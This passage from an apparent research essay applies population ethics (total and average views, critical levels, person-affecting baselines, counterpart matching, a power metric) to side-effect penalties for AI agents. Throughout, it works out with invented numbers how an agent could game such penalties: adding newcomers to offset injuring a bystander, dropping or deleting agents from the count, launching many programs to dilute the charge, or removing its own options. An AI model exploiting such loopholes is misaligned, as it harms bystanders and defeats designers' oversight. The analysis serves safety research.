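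| Bystander injured, then dropped | 0 | 30 |
| Bystander injured, then dropped, newcomer added | 0 | 40 |

Dropping the victim lowers the total value because the victim's value of 2 was part of it. Creating one agent with value 10 raises the total to 42, which is higher than it was at the start, but the injured bystander is no better off. In the last row, the AI agent has replaced a person with an equally well-off stranger, and both totals are the same as in the row where it did nothing.

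The indexed formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, with every coefficient at 1, would allow this offsetting if its list could grow. Their capped formula blocks offsetting between separate entries on a fixed list, but on a growing list the result depends on the newcomer's cap. If the capped formula is a plain sum with a weight of 1 on each entry, and the software records a value of 0 for the time before the newcomer existed, the newcomer adds nothing and the total stays at 32. If the software instead uses the newcomer's first measured value as the cap, the total rises to 42, as it would without a cap.

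Whether the agent then does more harm depends on how the designer uses the total. If the designer adds it to the task reward, injuring the bystander lowers the total by 8 and earns 5 in task reward. Because the total is separable, these amounts are the same with or without a newcomer, so an agent that can create the newcomer without injuring the bystander will do so. Under an average, by contrast, newcomers change how much the injury lowers the score.

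The protection fails if the agent can't add a newcomer without injuring the bystander. For example, a server may have room for a new program of value 10 only if the agent shuts down a service the bystander relies on, at a loss of 8. Doing both raises the total by 2, so the agent does both even if its task gives it no reason to. The protection also fails if the designer uses the total as a limit. A rule that the total must never fall below 40 forbids the injury alone but permits it if the agent also adds a newcomer.

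A sum of values can also distract the agent from its task. Under dilution, each added program reduced the penalty by less than the one before, and the agent stopped at 196. If each program instead has value 0.01 and launching it reduces the task reward by 0.001, the ten-thousandth program raises the score by 0.009, the same as the first, and the agent has no reason to stop before the server is full. The test that Krakovna and colleagues use for interference incentives would detect this, though, because adding anyone with a positive value still scores higher than doing nothing when the task reward is set to zero.

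If values are negative, the incentive reverses. In the experiments in *Be Considerate*, agents lose a point per step, so four bystanders who each need ten more steps have a total value of −40. Removing one of them raises the total to −30. Subtracting 20 from everyone's value would change a bystander's value from 10 to −10, but it wouldn't affect any choice the agent makes when the list of people counted is fixed. A designer who tests only with a fixed list therefore can't tell whether the agent has a reason to create people or to remove them.

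### Total utilitarianism and the repugnant conclusion

Total utilitarianism is the view that the value of a population is its total welfare. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, writes this total as $N \times Q$, the number of people times their average wellbeing. A world of 100 people at level 10 is then as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, because each contains 1,000 units of wellbeing.

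Derek Parfit raised the most prominent objection, which he called the repugnant conclusion. No matter how good the lives in one world are, total utilitarianism ranks it below a world where every life is barely worth living, if enough people live in the second world. The same arithmetic applies to a penalty based on total value. One newcomer with value 8 offsets the bystander's injury, as do eight with value 1 each or 8,000 with value 0.001 each. Participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments tended to reject even much milder trades.

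A growing number of ethicists nevertheless accept the conclusion, according to *Population Ethics*. Some of them distrust the intuition against it. People are bad at imagining very large numbers, so they may not grasp how much a vast number of small goods adds up to. They may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one, though by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. Or they may imagine themselves living in one of the two worlds and choose the one where they would be better off.

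Others point out that the conclusion can be derived without any premise about totals. Parfit's mere addition paradox is the best-known argument of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that world A contains 100 people at welfare level 10. World A+ adds 100 people at level 8, whose existence harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. World B contains 200 people at level 9.5. It has a higher total than A+, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than A+, and therefore better than A. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Impossibility theorems show that any theory that avoids this result must give up some other attractive principle.

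These are serious arguments about which outcomes are better, but they don't make total value a good basis for a side-effect penalty. A designer adds the penalty to stop the agent from causing effects nobody asked for, and 8,000 new beneficiaries are such an effect. The defence also assumes that every added life is worth living. A program with a value of 0.001 meets that condition only if the designer has set the zero point of the value scale correctly, and as the negative values showed, the designer can't check this with tests on a fixed list.

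### A sum of powerlessness

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is also built on a sum, but it treats additional people in the opposite way. It first appeared in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and they derived it again from a longer list of axioms in a revised paper of August 2026. The aggregate, as before, is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

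A person who can choose any one of $k$ goals and be sure of attaining it has a power $I_h$ of $\log_2 k$ bits. With $\xi = 1$, someone with no choice (0 bits) adds 1 to the sum, someone who can choose between two goals adds 1/2, and someone who can choose among four adds 1/4. The sum therefore measures how powerless people are, and the minus sign in front of the logarithm makes the score rise as they gain power.

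Under the axiom Heitzig and Potham call "Disempowerment Focus", adding a human of unlimited power leaves $P$ unchanged. Another axiom requires $P$ to rise whenever anyone's power rises. Together, these axioms imply that adding anyone with limited power lowers $P$. If the newcomer's power then grew without limit, $P$ would keep rising towards its level before the newcomer arrived, so the arrival must have lowered it.

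The 2025 paper uses the same sum without this axiom. Its assumptions would also allow adding a constant to every term, which doesn't change the ranking when the number of people is fixed. The axiom sets the constant to zero. In population ethics terms, this puts the critical level at infinity, so adding a person never counts as an improvement, however powerful that person is. Heitzig and Potham adopt the axiom because their main worry is disempowerment and they want the most powerful to have no weight in the limit.

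The following figures are not in either paper, but they follow from the formula with $\xi = 1$.

| Power of the people counted, in bits | Sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.25 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 | Infinite |

Adding a third person with the same power as the first two lowers $P$ from 1 to 0.42. To bring it back to 1, each of the three would need six attainable goals instead of four. When $n$ people have equal power $I$, $P$ is $I - \log_2 n$, so one person with four attainable goals scores 2, while a billion people with about a billion goals each score only 0.1. Ranking one person with few options above a billion people with far more options each is close to the reverse of the repugnant conclusion.

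If one of the original two people loses all power, $P$ falls to −0.32 if the formula still counts that person. If the formula drops them, $P$ rises to 2, which is higher than if they had kept their power. Dropping the least powerful person also raises $P$ the most. With three people at 2, 2 and 0 bits, $P$ is −0.58. Dropping one of the stronger two raises it to −0.32, and dropping the powerless one raises it to 1.

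For a fixed set of people, the formula strongly protects the weakest. Heitzig and Potham show that with $\xi = 1$, if two people have one bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away the other's last choice between two goals. With $\xi = 2$, raising the power of three others is still not enough. But the proof assumes that the person who loses that choice is still counted in the sum.

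If a designer subtracted the drop in $P$ from a task reward, the penalty would also depend on how many unaffected people there are. Taking all power from one of two people with 2 bits each lowers $P$ by 1.32, but doing the same to one person in a thousand lowers it by only 0.004. $P$ ranks outcomes separably, but the logarithm shrinks the differences as the population grows. The 2025 paper instead raises the sum to an exponent slightly above 1 and uses the negative of the result as the robot's reward. With the exponent of 1.1 from its experiment, the same harm lowers the reward by 0.81 among two people and by 1.43 among a thousand.

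The set of humans is fixed in both papers, so an agent that follows the formula as written cannot add or drop anyone. The proofs compare populations of different sizes only across separate situations, never before and after an action. If the formula is taken literally, a human who dies would remain in the sum with little or no power, which is the −0.32 case and not the 2.

The appendices contain no births, no deaths and no change in the set of people counted. An alternative version in the 2026 paper first combines each person's power over a lifetime, with a discount that could depend on life expectancy, but it also keeps the set fixed. The closest case is in the 2025 supplement, where a robot can provide a person with a pill that causes a permanent coma. The comatose person stays in the sum but has 0 bits of power, because their only attainable goal is staying alive. If the person could otherwise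 attain about 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million.

The robot's caution depends on that entry. With exponents chosen for simple arithmetic, its reward per step is −0.01 while the person is awake and −1 during the coma. If its software stopped counting people in comas, the sum during the coma would be empty and the reward would be 0, the highest possible. The robot would then get the most reward if the person took the pill.

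Both papers leave open population ethics and the question of who counts as human, treating them as issues for very large contexts. But the pill example has only one human, so who stays in the sum can matter in very small contexts too.

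## Critical levels and weights that depend on population size

A plain total has a critical level of zero, because adding an agent with value 0 leaves it unchanged. Heitzig and Potham's formula puts the level at infinity. Welfare economists have worked out several rules in between, mainly to avoid the repugnant conclusion without taking on the faults of an average. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, compare the main ones. The rule they defend, critical-level utilitarianism, subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from each person's wellbeing before adding up:

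$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\alpha) = n(\mu-\alpha)$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s lifetime wellbeing, $n$ is the number of people and $\mu$ is their average wellbeing. A wellbeing of 0 means the life is as good for the person as having no experiences at all. An extra person raises the score if their wellbeing is above $\alpha$ and lowers it if below, so $\alpha$ is the critical level. If $\alpha$ is positive, a life barely worth living lowers the score, and no number of such lives can score higher than a smaller population of very good ones.

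### Adding and removing agents

Blackorby and colleagues wrote these formulas to rank complete histories of the world. The scores below apply them as penalty rules to the four bystanders, with values in place of lifetime wellbeing and a critical level of 5. The figures are not from their paper.

| Outcome | Plain total | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 40 | 20 |
| One bystander injured | 32 | 12 |
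| Bystander injured, newcomer with value 10 added | 42 | 17 |
| Bystander injured, 8,000 newcomers with value 0.001 added | 40 | −39,980 |
| Bystander injured, then dropped | 30 | 15 |

The injury lowers both scores by 8, because $\alpha$ has no effect while the group stays the same. A newcomer needs a value of 13 to offset the injury, compared with 8 under the plain total. The 8,000 newcomers with values barely above zero now lower the score greatly.

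An agent can still offset the injury by adding enough newcomers just above the critical level, such as 80 with value 5.1. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, calls the population version of this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any world there is a better one where everyone's wellbeing is at most barely above the critical level. How bad this conclusion is depends on how good a life at the critical level is.

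A critical level can also reward removing agents, as the last row shows. Dropping the injured bystander lowers the plain total from 32 to 30, but with a critical level of 5 it raises the score from 12 to 15. Adding an agent with value $v$ changes the score by $v-\alpha$, and removing the same agent changes it by $\alpha-v$. Raising $\alpha$ therefore weakens the reward for adding an agent by as much as it strengthens the reward for removing one.

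This can change what the acting agent does. If the score has a weight of 1 and injuring the bystander earns 5 units of task reward, the injury alone lowers the score by more than the agent gains. Injuring the bystander and then dropping them from the count lowers the score by 5, which equals the task reward. With a critical level of 6, the same two actions lower the score by only 4, so the agent takes them.

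The agent also has a reason to remove agents it never harmed. Under a plain total, an agent that could easily launch programs with value 0.01 had no reason to stop until the server was full. With a critical level of 5, it launches none, but it gains 4.99 for every such program it deletes. Deleting a thousand that are already running raises the score by 4,990, which is more than 600 injuries would lower it.

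All this assumes that removed agents are no longer counted in the sum. Blackorby and colleagues count everyone who ever lives, so killing someone shortens a life without changing $n$. If the penalty likewise keeps an entry with value 0 for the removed bystander, the score falls from 12 to 10 and the reward for removal disappears.

### The sadistic conclusion

With a positive critical level, adding people whose wellbeing is positive but below that level also makes an outcome worse, and adding enough of them can make it worse than adding one person with a terrible life would. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion in 2000. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) say that a rule implies the sadistic conclusion if adding only people with negative wellbeing to a population can be better than adding only people with positive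 wellbeing to the same population.

Suppose a job needs extra programs, and the AI agent can start either one program with value −10 or four with value 1 each. With a critical level of 5, the first option lowers the score by 15 and the second by 16, so the agent starts the miserable program. Averages have the same fault, as Tarsney and colleagues showed with an example of one bad life and two mildly good ones.

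Blackorby and colleagues accept the sadistic conclusion as a consequence of a positive critical level. They illustrate the level's effect with a case adapted from Parfit. A parent of a disabled child can spend money on that child's care, which gives the parent a lifetime wellbeing of 6 and the child 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the money on that one, which gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Total wellbeing favours the second option by 12 to 11, against many people's moral intuitions. Any critical level above 1 reverses the ranking, because the second option contains one more person.

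They also have two replies to the charge of sadism. The first is that a huge population of lives below the critical level scores badly because each added life made things worse, and the rule implies that such lives should not be added. The second is that an option with an average above the critical level always beats one with an average below it. If an option with an average above that level is available, nobody has to choose between a few miserable lives and many barely good ones.

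The second reply works for the definition in their own paper, which compares a population where everyone has a bad life with one where everyone has a good life, but it fails for additions to an existing group. If the four bystanders are unharmed, adding the program with value −10 gives a score of 5 and an average of 6. Adding the four programs with value 1 gives a score of 4 and an average of 5.5. Both averages are above the critical level, yet the agent starts the program with value −10. An AI agent acts on a world that already has people in it, so the definition about additions is the relevant one for a penalty.

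Critics argue that no setting of $\alpha$ is satisfactory. According to Greaves, a low critical level makes the Weak Repugnant Conclusion nearly as bad as the original, while a high one makes the sadistic conclusion worse. Bykvist (2007) argues that if the critical level is that of a fairly good life, a population of miserable people ranks above a much larger population of people with good lives, and the sadistic conclusion then "deserves its name". A designer has a similar problem with the penalty, because a low level leaves a large reward for adding agents and a high one creates a large reward for removing them.

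### Rules that switch with the average or the headcount

Blackorby and colleagues also introduced a rule meant to avoid both conclusions, restricted critical-level utilitarianism. It uses a different formula depending on the average:

$$W=\begin{cases} n(\mu-\alpha) & \text{if } \mu>\alpha\\ \mu/\alpha-1 & \text{if } 0<\mu\le\alpha\\ n\mu-1 & \text{if } \mu\le 0\end{cases}$$

Any population with a positive average now outranks any population with a negative average, so the rule avoids the sadistic conclusion as their paper defines it, but not Arrhenius's version. In the example of the extra programs, both options leave the average above 5, where the restricted and unrestricted rules have the same formula, so the agent again starts the program with value −10.

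The rule also violates separability, which Blackorby and colleagues call existence independence. They add the long-dead mathematician Euclid to the family with the disabled child, set $\alpha$ to 2, and show that the parent's better choice depends on how happy Euclid was. If Euclid's lifetime wellbeing was 10, caring for the first child scores 15 and having a second child scores 14 (misprinted as 18 in the paper). If it was −14, the scores are −4 and −3, so having a second child becomes the better choice.

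The restricted rule has another weakness when used as a penalty, though not when used to rank histories. In the middle range, its score stays between −1 and 0 however many agents there are. Suppose the four bystanders each start at value 4 instead of 10, and an injury lowers one of them by 8, to −4. The average falls from 4 to 2 and the score from −0.2 to −0.6. A task reward of 5 outweighs that drop of 0.4, so the agent injures the bystander. The unrestricted rule would subtract 8, which would deter the agent. The restricted rule's three branches only rank outcomes, so the distances between scores have no meaning, but a designer who adds the score to a task reward relies on those distances.

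Blackorby and colleagues' number-sensitive rule lets the critical level depend on population size. It subtracts $c_0$ from the first person's wellbeing, $c_1$ from the second's and so on, which gives $\sum_i (u_i-c_{i-1})$. The ranking can then depend on the number of unaffected people, though still not on their wellbeing. If the critical level is 0 for populations of up to three and 9 for larger ones, having a second child is better if Euclid is the only other person who ever lived, but worse if he had an equally well-off twin.

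A critical level that rises with population size might appeal to a designer who wants the agent to serve a few newcomers without filling a server. But raising the level still increases the reward for removing someone. Suppose the level is 0 for an agent joining a group of up to three and 9 for one joining a larger group, and five agents each have value 8. Only the fifth joins a group larger than three, so their score is 40 minus 9, or 31. Removing any one of them raises it to 32.

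Blackorby and colleagues show that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a rule treats everyone alike, improves whenever someone gains and nobody loses, has no sudden jumps for a fixed population, and has a critical level for every population. They prove that no such rule can also avoid negative critical levels, ignore how well off unaffected people are (existence independence), and avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, even with their own version of the sadistic conclusion. They choose existence independence over avoiding the sadistic conclusion, partly because nobody has data on the wellbeing of the dead. They suspect that lack of information will force decision-makers to ignore unaffected people anyway, so the choice that matters in practice is where to set the critical level.

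### Multiplying the average by a function of the headcount

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from a different intuition, that an extra person matters more when there are few people than when there are many. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave rules of this kind the general form

$$f(n)\,\mu$$

where $f$ is positive and does not fall as $n$ rises. If $f(n)=n$, this is the total, and if $f$ is constant, it is the average. Hurka's idea was a compromise in which $f$ rises almost in proportion to $n$ at first and then levels off. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, because with an upper limit $f^*$ on $f$, lives at a tiny level $\varepsilon$ can never be worth more than $f^*\varepsilon$ however many there are.

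But if $f$ levels off, the rule gives up existence independence, and Bossert and colleagues show that it then implies Arrhenius's version of the sadistic conclusion. It also has negative critical levels when the average is negative, so it can favour adding someone whose life is bad. The same problem affects any rule whose score rises with both the total and the average. Suppose everyone has wellbeing −10. Adding a person at 0 raises the average and leaves the total unchanged, so it counts as an improvement. Adding a person at −10 leaves the average unchanged and lowers the total, so it counts as worse. The critical level must therefore lie between −10 and 0. A designer who combined the two scores as a compromise would get this result whenever values are negative, as they are in the experiments of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues.

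Support for these rules is mixed, even among the people who developed them. *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (Ng, 1989) recommends the plain total for impartial comparisons and keeps the dampened version for cases where people choose to favour their own interests. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson, 2021) combines such rules with plausible estimates of how many people will ever live and how well off they will be. It finds that a rule that counts even a few additions of good lives as improvements leads to conclusions that opponents of the repugnant conclusion should find just as repugnant.

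The weight $f(n)=\sqrt n$ lies between those for the average and the total, and it never levels off as $n$ grows. It gives the four bystanders a score of 20 before the injury and 16 after it. Dropping the injured bystander from the count raises the score to $\sqrt3\times10$, or about 17.3. The critical level with four agents and an average of 8 is about 3.8, so leaving out anyone with a lower value gives a higher score than counting them.

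A designer could instead multiply the average loss by $f(n)$. For a total loss $L$, the penalty is then $f(n)L/n$, and adding $m$ unaffected agents changes it to

$$\frac{f(n+m)}{n+m}\,L$$

The two are equal for every $n$ and $m$ only if $f(n)/n$ is the same for every $n$. Then $f(n)=kn$ for some constant $k$, and the penalty is $k$ times the total loss. With any other $f$, adding or removing unaffected agents changes the penalty at some group sizes. For the injury with a loss of 8, the penalties at a weight of 1 are as follows.

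| $f(n)$ | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\sqrt n$ | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| $n$ (total loss) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| $n^2$ | 32 | 64 | 128 |

If $f$ grows more slowly than $n$, unaffected agents reduce the measured harm. If it grows faster, as in the last row, the acting agent gains by sending uninvolved people away before it does damage.

The square root slows dilution, since halving the penalty takes 12 additions instead of 4, but the agent doesn't necessarily add fewer programs. With a weight of 2.5, the penalty for the injury is 10 before any additions. If each launch reduces the task reward by 0.001, the agent does best by launching about 460 programs, compared with 196 under the average. The penalty and the launches together reduce its score by about 1.4, which is less than the 5 units it gains from the injury, so it launches the programs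 and injures the bystander.

A designer could follow Hurka's idea more closely by setting $f(n)=n$ up to 100 agents and holding it at 100 after that. The agent would then gain nothing from the first 96 additions. This stops an agent that gives up 0.5 of task reward for each addition, but not one that gives up 0.001. Blackorby and colleagues object to such thresholds in ethics because they give moral weight to particular numbers of people. They also see no way to define a large population without referring to how many people the solar system or the universe could support. The designer of a penalty could at least base the threshold on how many programs the agent has permission to start.

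### A range of neutral levels

Every rule so far makes adding a person neutral at one level of wellbeing at most, but many people think that adding a person is usually neither good nor bad in itself. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality, and he thinks it covers a wide range of lives between the bad and the extremely good. He points out that when economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people saved but almost never those people's descendants, who would greatly outnumber them.

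Broome proved that no critical level can satisfy that intuition. Suppose the acting agent can add a fifth person to the four bystanders, and that same person would have a value of either 6 or 3. If both additions were neutral, meaning that they left things equally good, each resulting group would be exactly as good as the original four, so the two groups would be equally good. But they contain the same five people, and one person is better off in the first group while nobody is worse off, so the groups can't be equally good. At most one level can therefore be neutral in this sense, although a rule may let that level vary with the population.

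The alternative is to replace the single critical level with a range. When two groups differ in size, the first is better only if it has the higher critical-level score at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 5, adding someone with a value above 5 makes the outcome better, and adding someone with a value below 0 makes it worse. Adding someone with a value in between makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

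This removes the reward for dropping the injured bystander. Dropping them lowers the score from 32 to 30 at a critical level of 0 but raises it from 12 to 15 at a critical level of 5, so the rule ranks neither outcome above the other. But the rule also gives the agent no reason to keep the bystander, and the designer must tell the agent what to do when outcomes are unranked.

According to *Population Ethics*, a range can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions if it includes neutral lives at the bottom and reaches up to clearly worthwhile lives at the top. But supporters of such a range cannot call a small world of excellent lives better than a vast one of lives barely worth living, because it leaves the two unranked. Gustafsson (2020), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, adds that the standard version implies a weak sadistic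 conclusion, that any population of bad lives is "not worse" than some population of good ones.

*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* raises six objections to rules of this family. One is that some of them make neutrality implausibly "greedy", meaning that a supposedly neutral addition can cancel out something bad. Suppose the agent lowers one bystander's value by 2, which is worse than doing nothing, and also adds a newcomer with value 4, which is neutral. The score rises from 40 to 42 at a critical level of 0, but falls from 20 to 17 at a critical level of 5. Because the two levels disagree, the combined change is no longer worse than doing nothing, even though the bystander still loses 2.

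Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, show that philosophers and economists have often treated two different rules as one. Critical-range utilitarianism, the rule described above, ranks one group above another of a different size only if its score is strictly higher at every level in the range. Critical-band utilitarianism requires a score at least as high at every level. In code the difference is only between > and ≥, but it matters when a value falls exactly at an end of the range, and an idle program might well have a value of exactly 0. If the range runs from 0 to 5 inclusive, deleting that program is an improvement under the band rule but neither better nor worse under the range rule.

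## Counting only those who exist in the baseline

With a critical range, an AI agent could hurt a bystander slightly, add a newcomer, and end up with an outcome that the rule no longer ranked below doing nothing. A person-affecting rule blocks this by leaving newcomers out of the sum. On such a rule, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, usually someone who exists in the baseline. Let $N_0$ be the set of agents in the baseline, $V_i^0$ the value of agent $i$ there, and $V_i$ its value after the action. The designer then bases the penalty on

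$$\sum_{i\in N_0}\max\big(0,\;V_i^0-V_i\big)$$

This is the total loss with a fixed list. It adds the restriction to $N_0$ to the capped formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, in which the list never changes.

The main argument for the rule is that harm is always harm to someone. The injured bystander has lost 8, and a stranger's good life doesn't restore any of it. Under a plain sum of values, adding one newcomer with value 10 more than made up for the injury. Under this rule, the loss stays at 8 however many happy newcomers the agent adds. Thornley argues against views of this kind in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* but grants their appeal. If someone declines to create a person who would have had a good life, no existing person is worse off, so the decision looks like a victimless crime.

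The rule also suits a side-effect penalty better than it suits a complete theory of ethics, because the penalty only has to stop the AI agent from doing damage, not settle how many agents there should be. Under this rule, the AI agent gains nothing by filling a server with contented programs. It also gains nothing by deleting idle ones, as long as the software keeps the entries of agents who disappear. The zero point of the value scale doesn't matter for anyone who exists both before and after, since a loss is a difference between two values.

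The rule penalizes any fall in the value of an agent that exists both in the baseline and after the action. If an agent exists only in the baseline, because the action killed it, deleted it or kept it from coming into existence, the penalty depends on the value the designer assigns to not existing. An agent that exists only after the action isn't in $N_0$, so it adds nothing to the sum, however well or badly it fares.

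### How the baseline decides who is protected

Thornley writes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that, on person-affecting views, the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on their "temporal or modal status", which roughly means when they exist or whether they would have existed anyway. In a side-effect penalty, the baseline determines who counts. With a starting-state baseline, the penalty protects whoever is present when the AI agent begins. With a do-nothing baseline that runs from the beginning, it protects whoever would have existed if the agent had never acted, including a child already due to be born. With a do-nothing baseline that restarts at every step, it protects whoever would exist if the agent did nothing at that step.

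The table shows what each baseline charges in four invented cases.

| What happens | Starting state | Do nothing, from the beginning | Do nothing, reset at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent injures a bystander, from 10 to 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A visitor arrives unprompted at 10, and the agent injures them, down to 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The agent launches a program at 10 and later cuts it to 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
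| The agent launches a program at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent might launch a program and then take away most of its memory. Two of the baselines give no penalty for this because the program is not on their lists. Resetting the baseline puts the program on the list once it is running, so the cut incurs a penalty of 9. But the agent can avoid that penalty by starting the program with its memory at 1, which no baseline penalizes, as the last row shows.

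The agent could also launch a program that begins at 10 and then declines to 1 without further interference. A baseline that resets at each step misses this kind of delayed harm, just as it misses the vase that the wind breaks after the agent leaves the door open. According to Krakovna and colleagues, designers usually add inaction rollouts, which project what will happen if the agent does nothing further. The projection after the latest action is then compared with the projection without it. Rollouts would penalize the agent for opening the door, but not for the program's decline. When the agent launches the program, the projection without the launch contains no program to compare it with, and at every later step the decline is already part of the default.

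A designer could combine the baselines, using the do-nothing baseline from the beginning for everyone it includes and a resetting baseline for newcomers once they exist. That would give the right penalty in the first three rows, but it still wouldn't protect a newcomer who starts out badly off.

### When the action changes who comes to exist

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem shows that a rule that leaves out newcomers can give no guidance on an important choice. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now, though she can't look after it well. The child has a hard life that is still worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, her child would have had a much better life. Most people say that she should have waited for her child's sake, but the later child would have been a different person. *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (Meacham, 2012) gives the first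 child a wellbeing of 5 and the second 10, with the mother at 10 either way. Neither child exists in the other outcome, so nobody is worse off than they could have been, and a person-affecting rule favors neither choice.

Ignoring people who are missing from the baseline may be tolerable when an AI agent is choosing between two programs to launch. It is harder to accept over long periods, because almost any action affects who is born later. *Infinite utility* (2021) concludes that any two futures plausibly end up with no individuals in common. If the agent acts, the distant future in a do-nothing baseline would then contain only people who never come to exist, and everyone who does exist at that point would be missing from the baseline.

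Suppose 1,000 people, each with value 10, would have been born if the agent had done nothing, and its action leads to 1,000 different people being born instead, each with value 3. If the penalty ignores people who are never born, it is 0. If it treats their absence as a value of 0, it is 10,000. Either way, the penalty would be the same if the replacements had value 10, because it doesn't count the replacements.

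Some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that either choice is permissible in Parfit's case. Risberg objects in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's reasoning would also permit creating a person whose life is not worth living instead of a different person whose life is good.

### Matching agents across outcomes

Parfit responded by reasoning as if the choice did not affect anyone's identity, which he called the No-Difference View. *Infinite utility* also discusses treating a "person at a time" as whoever is born at a given moment, not as a particular individual. A designer could similarly list positions, such as the next patient in bed 4, and compare whoever fills each one.

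Meacham has a more general method. His rule compares each individual with their peak, the highest wellbeing they would have under any option open to the agent. The harm of an outcome is the sum of the shortfalls of everyone who exists in it, and the agent should choose an option with the least harm. To decide who counts as the same individual in two outcomes, he uses what he calls a saturating counterpart relation, which has four conditions:

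1. Each individual has at most one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two individuals share one.
2. Anyone who exists before the choice has a counterpart who is indistinguishable from them up to that moment.
3. As many individuals as possible have counterparts.
4. No other pairing that meets the first three conditions gives the outcome less harm.

In Parfit's case, the girl pairs with herself, and the two possible children then pair with each other. Having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she should wait. The method also avoids the repugnant conclusion. If the choice is between ten people with welfare 100 and any larger number with welfare 1, ten people in the large population have counterparts in the small one who are 99 better off. Creating the large population does 990 units of harm, and creating the small one does none.

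Matching would also fix the long-run penalty. The 1,000 future people with a value of 3 would be paired with the 1,000 with a value of 10 in the baseline, for a total loss of 7,000. If the replacements were equally well off, the loss would be zero. The second condition prevents the agent from counting a newcomer as the counterpart of a bystander it has killed. But if the action led to 1,000 people with a value of 10 and 1,000 with a value of 2, the fourth condition would pair the better-off thousand with the baseline population. The others would have no counterparts, so their low values would add nothing to the penalty.

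A researcher at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours objects that the counterparts may have nothing in common, and that the fourth condition looks designed to produce the desired answers, in *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Meacham allows that further conditions could make the pairings more natural. His fallback is to treat the pairings as only a device for making moral judgements, which need not match who anyone really is. That might satisfy a designer, since the software only needs to compute a sensible charge. But the argument for counting only people in the baseline was that harm is harm to someone. If a translation program is paired with an unrelated scheduling program that never ran, the charge is no longer for harm to either of them.

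### One newcomer with two possible values

A related problem arises even when everyone agrees on who the newcomer is. Suppose the AI agent can launch no program, launch a program that will have value 3, or launch the same program with value 9. If the baseline is no launch, the program isn't counted, so the penalty is 0 for either launch and both tie with launching nothing. But the program is 6 better off with value 9 than with value 3, so launching it at 9 seems better.

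These judgements conflict if a tie means that two outcomes are equally good, as in Broome's proof about neutral levels. The baseline formula keeps the two ties and drops the judgement that 9 is better than 3, so the agent launches the version at 3 if doing so earns it 0.01 more in task reward.

Meacham's reply, to the same problem with values of 5 and 10, is that the harm of an option depends on what else is available. For values of 3 and 9, his rule gives these charges:

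| Options available | No launch | Launch at 3 | Launch at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch, or 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| No launch, or 9 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 or 9 | – | 6 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Launching at 3 is permissible when the only alternative is not launching, but not when the agent could also launch at 9. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard principle of decision theory that requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when a third becomes available.

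Meacham argues that breaking the principle is an advantage, because it resolves Parfit's mere addition paradox. In his version, the first world has ten people at welfare level 10, the second adds ten people at 5, and the third has twenty people at 9. His rule matches most people's intuitions about each pair of worlds. It permits either of the first two, favors the third over the second, and favors the first over the third. When all three are available, the harms are 0, 40 and 10, so the agent should choose the first. He proves that no rule can match all three intuitions, always permit at least one option, and also respect the principle.

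This reply is riskier for an AI agent that can change its own options. If the agent deletes the settings that would have given the program a value of 9, only two options remain, and launching at 3 no longer incurs a penalty. The designer can prevent this by fixing the set of options at the start of the episode. Meacham's rule also compares existing people with their peaks, so an agent that could raise a bystander from 10 to 15 is penalized 5 for doing nothing. This creates an interference incentive of the kind that Krakovna and colleagues set out to avoid. A designer could keep the do-nothing baseline for everyone already in it and compare only newcomers with the best version available.

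Thornley develops the point about added options with a case involving two possible people. The choice is first between creating Amy at welfare 1 and creating Bobby at welfare 100. If Meacham's rule compares people only with themselves, neither option does any harm. Then a third option is added, creating both at 10. The harms are now 9 for creating Amy alone, 0 for creating Bobby alone and 90 for creating both. An option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry and switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. The change does not help Amy, because the possibility of giving her a better life counts against creating her at all, and the rule now requires creating Bobby alone.

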